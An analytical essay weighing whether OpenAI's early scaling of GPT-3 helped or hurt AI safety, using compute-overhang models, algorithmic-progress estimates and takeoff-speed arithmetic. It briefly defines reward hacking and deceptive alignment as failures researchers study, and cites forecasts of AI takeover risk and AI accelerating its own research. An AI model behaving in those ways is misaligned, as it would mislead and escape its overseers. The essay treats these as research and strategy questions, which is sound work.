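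### A gain that grows with compute

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch to transformers, which matters more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. As compute *C* increased, the loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.089) for transformers of roughly the 2017 design. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

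C^(0.089/0.067) ≈ C^1.33

The transformer's advantage grows with compute, C, as C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase. If researchers had trained only very small models, the transformer would have looked like one useful improvement among several. With a million times more compute, the same method's advantage would be about a hundred times larger.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues took as the budget for 2023, they extrapolated a gain of 352 times from the switch to transformers alone. A better balance between model size and data added 3.7 times and everything else 2.6 times, for a total of about 3,360. (Their budget follows the trend for notable models, and GPT-3 had already used over 20 times as much.)

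The 352 figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* pointed out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is better supported, since Droppo and Elibol found the same pattern in speech models in 2021.

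If a pause had begun in 2020, counting the chips available for a late rush and then adding this gain would count the same improvement twice. Nearly everyone building large language models had switched to transformers by then, and the scaling laws of January 2020 already described how transformers improve with compute. A transformer trained in 2026 with 1,000 times GPT-2's compute would have about ten times GPT-2's advantage over an LSTM, but its loss would be what the scaling law predicted. Gundlach and colleagues found that a series of growing transformers appears to improve in efficiency by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

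### Progress with small models since 2019

For a pause that starts in 2020, the comparison has to start from GPT-2. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1 per cent of GPT-2's compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better recipes gave a gain of 3.7 times and better data gave 12 times. Together they gave 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, much less than the 500 times implied by a halving every eight months.

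Other comparisons suggest larger gains. Nanochat, a small model discussed in Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost about $73 to train, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes guessed that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in this roughly 600-fold drop, which leaves a factor of about 100 for better methods and data. Epoch AI estimated a gain of 2 to 5 times a year by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

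But nanochat and gpt-oss-20b came after large models, which can write, select and grade training text for smaller ones. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which learned from the larger BERT and kept 97 per cent of its capabilities for about 3 per cent of the compute. Without large models, researchers couldn't have trained smaller ones this way. The text collections that Patel and Han used are mostly filtered web pages, so 15 times is probably closer to what researchers could have achieved without scaling.

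A late rush to build large models might not get even those gains in full. Patel and Han thought careful filtering might matter less for large models, which have room to learn from both good and poor text. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found that three improvements that should help at any size together gave a 3.5-fold gain in a model with about 50 million parameters, but only a 1.8-fold gain in one with 110 million. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the smaller gain in the larger model is a reason not to assume that gains in small models carry over in full.

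### Compute as an ingredient of research

Less compute would also have meant fewer experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes 50% of the time, as estimated by the evaluation group METR. In the model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods. Methods improve through experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so steady progress in methods requires steady growth in experimental compute. If the growth rate of compute halves in the model, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

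That version leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, using estimates for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. In this version, if experimental compute grows by a factor of *e* each year and the number of researchers by a factor of *r*, methods eventually improve each year by a factor of

(e^0.33 × r^0.67)^0.95

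To apply the formula to a pause, suppose compute for experiments grows 5 times a year with scaling, but only 1.35 times a year without it, because chips improve while spending stays flat.

| | Growth in compute | Growth in researchers | Improvement in methods per year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling continues | 5 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | About 120 times |
| Pause, field still grows | 1.35 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | About 11 times |
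| Pause, field stays the same size | 1.35 times | None | 1.1 times | About 2 times |

The figure in the middle row is close to Patel and Han's 15 times, although the two methods have little in common. The middle row's figure may be too generous, because the success of scaling was part of the reason AI companies hired so many researchers.

Whitfill and colleagues used the simpler version to forecast what would happen if OpenAI's compute followed the company's own projections, which slow down after about 2028. AI would reach 50 per cent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80 per cent reliability on them seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. The dates extend a trend that ended in 2025, so the delays are more useful than the dates.

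The model assumes that more compute leads to better methods. The historical data cannot confirm this, because compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, as they would have if methods had improved independently of compute. To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Methods hardly vary within a family, so the comparison supports the link between training compute and time horizon but cannot show that compute improves methods.

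### How much compute past discoveries used

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. The transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used to train GPT-2. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would still have allowed about half of the innovations, so Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

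The list looks less favourable to a world of small models if we leave out the 11 of its 36 innovations that came before GPT-3. Of the 25 that came after it, 12 used no more compute than GPT-2. Six of those 12 are ways of spreading training across many chips, which researchers would hardly have needed if models had stayed small. The other six include rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention (a faster way of computing attention on graphics chips), both useful for models of almost any size.

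Barnett's compute estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to check that a method still helps at scale. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the typical requirement has been rising by about 2.5 times a year, though that may partly be because researchers had more compute available.

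### Which advances needed large models first

*Compute-optimal training* means dividing a compute budget well between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised devoting most of a growing budget to model size. DeepMind corrected this in March 2022 with a model called Chinchilla and experiments that used about 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, about half at GPT-2's level and about 90 per cent at GPT-3's.

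OpenAI had not followed the old advice exactly, which would have given GPT-3 about 500 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. The same formula suggests that a well-balanced model could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of its compute. Ho and colleagues similarly put the gain for the largest models at 2 to 4 times. Byrnes suggested that nobody found the mistake earlier because it made little difference until models became very large, and because finding it took many expensive training runs. In a world of small models the mistake would probably have survived, but a late rush to scale up could have corrected it fairly soon, as DeepMind did 22 months after GPT-3.

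*Mixture of experts* divides part of a model into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token, as in Google's GShard. The idea dates from 1991, and Noam Shazeer and others at Google tested it in language models in 2017. GShard did not depend on GPT-3, since Google published it only a month after GPT-3 appeared. But Sanderson and colleagues argue that the method's benefits are greatest above 10²³ FLOP, because choosing between experts and spreading them across chips is hardly worthwhile in a small model. Estimates of the gain range from about 2 to 20 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that disagree about the size of the gain but both find that it grows with compute. This is the best example of a method that a pause would have left for later use, since researchers already knew it but had not yet got its full benefit.

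*Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning* depended much more on large models. The model tries to solve a problem step by step, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. If it never gets a correct answer, there is nothing to strengthen. With 64 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.6 per cent chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that this kind of training began to work once ordinary language models were good enough to get some reward. Epoch AI thought this training would probably have been a waste of time on models like GPT-2.

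It is unclear how large a model had to be for reasoning training to work. Better data might have made a small model good enough, and Forethought found suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the gain from reasoning training grows with scale. Researchers also took years to make reasoning training work after they had large models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, more than four years after GPT-3.

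A late rush to scale would therefore have begun with fewer new methods than defenders of early scaling might fear, but it could have found the missing ones quickly. Forethought argues that more compute makes such methods easier to notice, because even a clumsy version beats a well-tuned older method by a wide margin. In its example, a discovery that would bring a 3-fold gain today would bring a 100-fold gain if it came later, when researchers could apply it to much larger models. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, progress in methods also adjusts within months to faster growth in compute. But the four-year gap between GPT-3 and o1 suggests that some discoveries would still take longer, even with plenty of chips.

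### Whether researchers would have turned elsewhere

With little compute, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that suit small models. They probably wouldn't have gone back to LSTMs, because Gundlach and colleagues found transformers about six times as efficient even at 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly a two-millionth of GPT-2's compute. They would more likely have worked harder on data and on getting the same result from fewer operations. DeepSeek later did such work with limited chips, and trained its V3 model in less than a tenth of the chip-hours that Meta used for a comparable one, according to Sanderson and colleagues.

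Researchers limited to small models would have found some ideas that were useless for large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as quoted by Epoch AI. Researchers would also have thrown away ideas that fail in small models but work in large ones. In tests by Sanderson and colleagues, a form of attention that looks at only some of the earlier tokens nearly doubled the compute needed in the smaller model but made almost no difference in the larger one.

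A completely different approach to AI is harder to rule out. If GPT-3 had not drawn attention to language models, DeepMind might have kept more people on the brain-inspired research that Gwern Branwen described. Byrnes expects that a later kind of AI will reach human level with very little compute and will not depend on large collections of human text. If so, progress with language models is little evidence of how soon it will come, and the first developers to find it could improve it very quickly on existing chips. If scaling language models drew researchers away from that approach, the early-scaling bet may have delayed a sudden takeoff, but it also funded many more of the chips that such a takeoff could use.

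## How the verdict changes with the baseline

The early-scaling bet pays off when

(months added to takeoff) × (worth of a month during takeoff) > (months lost before takeoff) × (worth of a month before takeoff)

Only the ratio between the two worths matters. Suppose that a month during takeoff is worth four earlier ones. Losing 6 months is then worthwhile if takeoff becomes more than 1.5 months longer, and losing 24 months requires a gain of more than 6. The ratios in this table are invented, and each figure is the number of months that takeoff must gain for the bet to break even:

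| Months lost before takeoff | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 24 | 24 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 48 | 48 | 12 | 4.8 |

If a month during takeoff is worth the same as a month before it (a ratio of 1), the bet is worthwhile only if takeoff gains more months than the world lost beforehand. Takeoff would then have to end later than it would have without the bet, which hardly any defender claims. The argument therefore works only if a month during takeoff is worth considerably more than a month before it.

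The formula also assumes that people use the extra time. If there is only a 50% chance that they do, the break-even gain doubles, so at a ratio of 4, takeoff must last 3 months longer to make up for losing 6 months.

### What a month during takeoff is worth

Paul Christiano gave the main reason for a high ratio when he defended his work on RLHF. He expected most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous. These systems can show the failures researchers worry about, such as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted) and deceptive alignment (behaving well in training while pursuing some other goal). The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) made the same point in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, arguing that safety researchers who studied the industrial robot arms of the 1970s would have learned nothing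 useful about today's AI.

AI can also do some of the safety work. Hadshar and Lintz describe the hope that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, so that people could supervise AI systems that do most of the research. One of their readers doubted that this would last, because people would struggle to evaluate an AI smarter than they are.

By late 2026 there was some evidence of how much AI can increase researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimated that AI might be making research staff at Anthropic about ten times as productive, and noted that the staff's own informal estimate was twelve. With the same help, safety researchers could do most of a year's work, by earlier standards, in one month of 2026. But the same AI also speeds up the research that makes models more powerful, so safety researchers would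 get more done each month but probably have fewer months before more powerful models arrive.

Better models do not make legislatures and international bodies work ten times faster. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate, a few extra months of takeoff cannot replace two lost years. For this kind of work, the ratio may be close to 1.

Even for experiments, later months are valuable only if researchers have time to learn from each model. The alignment researchers Alexander spoke to in 2023 were already busy with existing systems. They thought more advanced models would help somewhat, but would have preferred to understand the current ones before the next generation came out. A ratio of 10 seems plausible for experiments on nearly dangerous systems, but not for every kind of preparation.

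### Safety research and public concern without capable models

The months lost before takeoff were worth little if nobody could have used them. Christiano's own research suggests that some safety work had to wait for better models. In mid-2017 he and a colleague tried to train an LSTM language model from human ratings, but the results were not promising enough to continue. OpenAI finished its first project of this kind in 2019, with better models. Christiano then hoped to test more ambitious methods, in which AI systems debate each other or divide a hard question into easier ones. He expected these methods to start working with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary scale by a factor of about 100.

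This history supports building larger models, but it also limits the credit due to GPT-3, because even the full-size model was too weak for much of the research. Christiano considered this the best argument that his work had made little difference. Researchers could have waited for better models and meanwhile studied whatever worked at a smaller scale.

Accounts of the field as a whole conflict. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz thought alignment research had been "essentially stuck" before GPT-3.5. A theorist writing on another forum reported steady progress every year, including the idea of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behavior in other situations. Both accounts are personal impressions, and both may be right, because theory can advance while experimenters have little to work with.

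Public concern is easier to date. Specialists worried about advanced AI long before GPT-3, and OpenAI itself began in 2015 partly because of such worries, but governments mostly reacted to the models. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Britain had held a summit on AI safety and the American president had issued an executive order on AI. The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* counted both as surprisingly good news. It is hard to imagine either happening in 2023 if the most capable public model had been GPT-2.

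However, early models also gave companies something to protect. Another reader of Hadshar and Lintz pointed out that OpenAI had successfully lobbied against heavy regulation in the European Union, where one issue was whether GPT-3 should count as high-risk.

Concern was still growing in November 2026. Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. In *Driverless*, the Canadian journalist Paul Wells (2026) wrote that the lectures made the danger feel "more real and urgent", though he had been reading about it for some time.

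If concern follows capability, a world that got large models later would also have become worried later, and many of the extra months would have passed without progress on regulation. That favours the bet, provided the concern comes early enough to be useful. Alexander describes the hope that a frightening but limited incident will happen five years before the really dangerous systems arrive, because five months would not give governments enough time to respond.

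### Whether early models added time or only moved it

Suppose that OpenAI brought both language models and general AI forward by a year. The period between them would be just as long, so the world would have lost a year before general AI and gained nothing in return. One forum commenter thought something like this was closest to the truth. On this view, general AI follows language models after a fairly predictable time, because language models are impressive and useful enough to drive its development.

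Building the first large model earlier does not necessarily bring AGI forward by the same amount, though, because AGI may also depend on chips, data centres and methods that take years to develop regardless. Christiano estimates that ChatGPT may have brought public excitement forward by up to 15 weeks but AGI by only 1 to 4 weeks. If GPT-3 had a similar effect, people gained time to study language models before takeoff, even if takeoff did not slow down.

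To include that benefit, the test needs a third period. In this invented example, a month before language models is worth 1 unit, a month with language models but before takeoff is worth 2, and a month during takeoff is worth 4.

| | Months before language models | Months with language models | Months of takeoff | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything comes 12 months earlier | −12 | 0 | 0 | −12 |
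| Language models come 12 months earlier, takeoff starts 6 months earlier and ends 5 months earlier | −12 | +6 | +1 | +4 |

In the second row, most of the benefit comes from the 6 extra months with language models, which are worth 12 units, while the longer takeoff adds only 4. Those extra months are probably a better argument for GPT-3 than Altman's claim about takeoff speed.

Early spending might even make takeoff faster. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats capability as the sum of the logarithms of money spent, computing power per dollar and software efficiency. Takeoff starts when the sum reaches a fixed level. If developers spend more early, they reach that level with less efficient software, which leaves more improvements for AI researchers to find during takeoff. Those improvements come quickly because they need no new factories. A larger training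 run also leaves its owner with more chips to run copies of the finished model.

When spending rose three times as fast before takeoff, the model's peak speed increased from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. With the extra copies included, it increased from 24 to 52. The post warns that these figures are illustrative and that some of the parameters are arbitrary. The model also assumes a fixed stock of software improvements that developers can find without large training runs, but the history of reasoning models suggests that some improvements depend on scale. A commenter added that spending headroom grows every year as factories make more AI chips, so using it early gives it less time to grow.

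Defenders of the bet also have to show that a late rush would be faster than the takeoff it would replace. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that a pause shortens takeoff only if developers can use up the overhang very quickly. If takeoff normally lasts two years and a rush takes 18 months, avoiding the rush lengthens takeoff by at most six months.

One reader of that post calculated that the jump after a three-year pause would be about 32,000-fold, because computing would be 64 times cheaper, algorithms would be 64 times better, and companies would be willing to spend 8 times as much. But a factor of 64 in three years requires chips to improve fourfold every year. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49-fold a year, the factor is only 3.3. Patel and Han's rate for small models gives a factor of 3.9 for algorithms. With the same 8-fold increase in spending, the jump is about 100-fold,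 which is still large enough to be dangerous.

### Whether takeoff looks gradual so far

By late 2026 AI was improving faster than before, but without a single large jump. The longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

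The clearest sign that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that its models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main reasons for this conclusion. The public evidence is a score based on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score grew 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included every developer's models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the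 current acceleration. Epoch AI also found faster progress on several measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that the speed-up may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

Over a longer period, progress looks smooth. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found only two sharp bends in the main trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, that progress may look gradual only afterwards, when everyone knows what to measure. ChatGPT, for example, hardly shows on a chart of training compute, but it seemed very sudden to most of the public.

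Forecasters disagree about what comes next. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration keeps reinforcing itself, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within the same period, unless developers slow down. Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that progress was several months ahead of AI 2027, a well-known scenario that many readers had considered extreme.

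Davidson (2026) was more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. METR's findings persuaded him that AI would soon automate AI research completely, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating. AI had doubled the pace of progress even though computing power grew no faster than before, which rules out the strictest theories that compute limits progress. A shortage of compute could still slow progress later, especially if the best new methods appear only in larger training runs.

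Christiano once proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The economy has not yet come close to either. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, takeoff will have been fast by his definition, despite six years of steadily improving language models.

The approach to takeoff has been gradual, but takeoff itself may be short. Suppose it lasts a year and the bet made it start a year earlier. If takeoff would have lasted nine months without the bet, then at a ratio of 4 the bet breaks even. Measurements of actual progress can't establish that counterfactual length.

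### Verdicts under the five baselines

The delays here are the estimates from earlier sections, and each verdict depends on them.

| Baseline | How much later AI would come | Effect on overhang | Who leads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished GPT-3 | Rivals' models perhaps 6 to 12 months later | Small | OpenAI, in private | Against publishing, unless the early warning was worth the lost time |
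| OpenAI does not scale | A similar model about 1 year later, and public knowledge of it about 2 years later | Slightly more idle chips and spending headroom | Probably DeepMind or Google | Close; depends on whether AGI would also have come later |
| No ChatGPT | AGI 1 to 16 weeks later | Very small | OpenAI, with fewer rivals | Slightly against the release; says little about scaling |
| Late rush | Several years later | Much more spending headroom and more idle chips, but fewer chips in total | Whoever spends fastest, possibly a state | For the bet, if the rush would have been very fast |
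| Agreed restraint | Later by as long as the agreement lasts | Depends on whether the agreement covers chip production | The companies that signed, unless somebody cheats | Strongly against the bet, if such an agreement was possible and ended gradually |

Publishing GPT-3 looks worst when compared with keeping it secret, because secrecy would have set off less of a race. The main downside of secrecy is that no one outside OpenAI could have studied the model or prepared for its successors.

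If OpenAI had not scaled, the change of leader might have mattered more than the delay. There might have been less of a race with DeepMind in the lead, since DeepMind was slower to publish. But OpenAI's founders thought a world led by Google would be worse. Anyone who agrees with them has a reason to support the bet that does not depend on takeoff speed.

The late rush is the defenders' best case, but the bet can still fail there. With four lost years and a ratio of 4, early scaling must lengthen takeoff by a year for the bet to succeed. If takeoff lasts only a year or two with early scaling, the rush would have had to finish within a year. That is possible if the existing chips were enough for dangerous AI, but unlikely if developers first had to build several years' worth of data centres. At a ratio of 10, early scaling has to lengthen takeoff by only about five months, which is much easier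 to believe.

An agreement to hold back could also lead to a rush. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for rapid progress after a limit on training compute. The first is that the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and the second is that developers can catch up to where they would have been without the limit. An agreement that relaxed its limits slowly would fail the first condition, and one that also restricted chip production would make the second much harder to meet.

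### Taking the cost and the benefit from the same baseline

If others would have scaled almost at once, OpenAI brought powerful AI forward very little and so did little harm by hurrying. It also prevented little overhang, because there would have been no long pause in which one could build up. If nobody else would have scaled for years, the harm and the benefit could both be large. Anyone judging the bet has to estimate both using the same assumption about when others would have scaled.

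The size of the possible mistake is clear from some invented numbers, again with a month of takeoff worth four earlier months:

| | Months lost before takeoff | Months added to takeoff | Net worth in earlier months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others scale almost at once | 2 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Nobody else scales for three years | 36 | 12 | +12 |
| Inconsistent defender | 2 | 12 | +46 |
| Inconsistent critic | 36 | 0.25 | −35 |

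Defenders of the bet are inconsistent if they claim both that Google would have built the same model two months later and that OpenAI prevented the sudden takeoff that would have followed years of delay. Critics can be inconsistent too, if they blame OpenAI for three lost years but assume that a field that had ignored large models for those three years would then have developed them at an ordinary pace.

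Hadshar and Lintz come close to the defender's mistake when they discuss releasing models. They suggest that if one company holds a model back, another may release a similar one after a delay, which makes the public's experience of AI less continuous. That is true, but a short delay causes only a small jump in what the public sees.

A long delay would not necessarily have ended in a fast takeoff, because manufacturers would have made fewer chips and researchers would have found fewer methods. A critic can therefore legitimately claim that OpenAI sped up AI by several years and prevented only a modest overhang, as long as the critic argues for this instead of assuming it. A defender who thinks others would have scaled at once cannot similarly claim that OpenAI made the takeoff much longer, and has to rely on other benefits, such as OpenAI's willingness to let the public use its models.

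People in 2020 did not know which history they were in. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that others would scale almost at once and a 20 per cent chance that nobody would for three years. The expected worth of the bet is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 12 = +1.6

If the longer delay would have shortened takeoff by only 6 months instead of 12, the second outcome is worth −12 and the expected worth falls to −3.2. The less likely history determines the answer because little is at stake in the more likely one.

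A reader of Hadshar and Lintz made a similar calculation about humanity's chance of survival. In one world, takeoff is fast whatever companies do and alignment is hard, so acceleration cuts the chance from 1 per cent to 0. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, so acceleration raises it from 5 per cent to 50. If the two worlds are equally likely, acceleration raises the overall chance from 3 per cent to 25. The increase comes from the assumed jump from 5 to 50 per cent, for which the reader gave no evidence.

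### Alexander's criticism and the best defence

Alexander compared Altman's 2023 statement to one from an oil company that promises to act responsibly once climate change becomes a real threat, but keeps drilling until then. Unlike oil drilling, a weak chatbot may do no harm by itself, but it reduces the time left for alignment research. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander thought this an overreaction, but the earlier date would leave alignment researchers 8 years instead of 20.

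He also pointed out that the case for gradual progress does not support going as fast as possible. A company that wanted people to adapt would release a model, wait until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. Instead, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 came out within four months.

In Alexander's view, giving up time now is worthwhile only if it gains time later, if the later time is worth much more, and if everyone behaves well at the critical moment. He doubted all three conditions. OpenAI's advances had not given it a secure lead because rivals soon had comparable models. The researchers he knew did not badly need stronger systems. The plan also required the companies racing in 2023 to give up profitable products for safety later.

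The first doubt has held up well. In the spring of 2026, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) described the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic as too close to call. Alexander overstated how quickly rivals matched GPT-3, since none published a comparable model for a year. But his argument that OpenAI "moved everyone forward together" is strongest if those rivals would not have scaled soon without OpenAI's example, and most of the evidence suggests that they would not have.

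The record on the third doubt is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026, but Christiano did not think developers were doing enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he wanted them to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft, and quoted him as saying "they should stop that right now". If companies do not slow down when it matters, the bet will not give the world the time that was meant to justify it.

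The best defence of training GPT-3 is that Alexander was writing about 2023, when OpenAI was already well ahead of what safety researchers could absorb. One researcher told him that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was "almost nothing worth experimenting on". GPT-3 came between those dates, close to the point when Christiano thought faster progress became harmful. Someone can therefore defend training GPT-3 without defending the speed of everything that followed.

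Defenders can also point out that few chips now lie idle. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that even four-year-old H100 chips have become more expensive to rent, because customers want every chip available. But according to the same essay, factories in late 2022 were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for games, and could easily switch to AI designs. More than two years of scaling after GPT-3 had used little of that capacity. Companies started using it on a large scale only after ChatGPT, so most of the credit for using it up belongs to that release, not to GPT-3.

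### The decision as it looked in 2020

In 2020, the research gave good reason to think that AGI was decades away. The leading forecast, Cotra's "Biological Anchors" report, estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when developers could afford it. Its central estimate was in the 2050s. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report gave less than a 10 per cent chance that AGI would arrive as early as most forecasters now expect.

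On that thirty-year forecast, bringing AI forward by a year shortened the time remaining by about 3 per cent, but the expected benefit of the bet was also small. Spending on AI would probably have reached its limit before takeoff whatever OpenAI did in 2020. In that case, under the model of overhangs described above, early spending has no effect on takeoff speed, though it does give researchers longer to study capable systems.

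The belief in scaling that made GPT-3 worth building was also a reason to worry about building it quickly. People at OpenAI who held that belief could not rely on the forecast of AGI in the 2050s. If larger models kept improving as they hoped, AGI might be much closer, and each lost month would be a larger share of the time left.

Hardly anyone in 2020 knew how important better methods would be. Cotra's report forecast that they would improve by about 30 per cent a year, but Epoch AI estimates that they improved by around 200 per cent. This was the report's largest error. It matters for the bet because buying more chips early does little to use up an overhang of better methods, unless large training runs help researchers find those methods sooner.

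Given what people knew, training GPT-3 was a defensible gamble. It was cheap, others seemed likely to try something similar soon, and safety researchers had few good models to study. Publishing is harder to defend on safety grounds. OpenAI could have studied the model privately for another year, shared it with a few outside researchers and watched for signs that a rival was close. The main risk of waiting was that a rival would publish first and take the credit.
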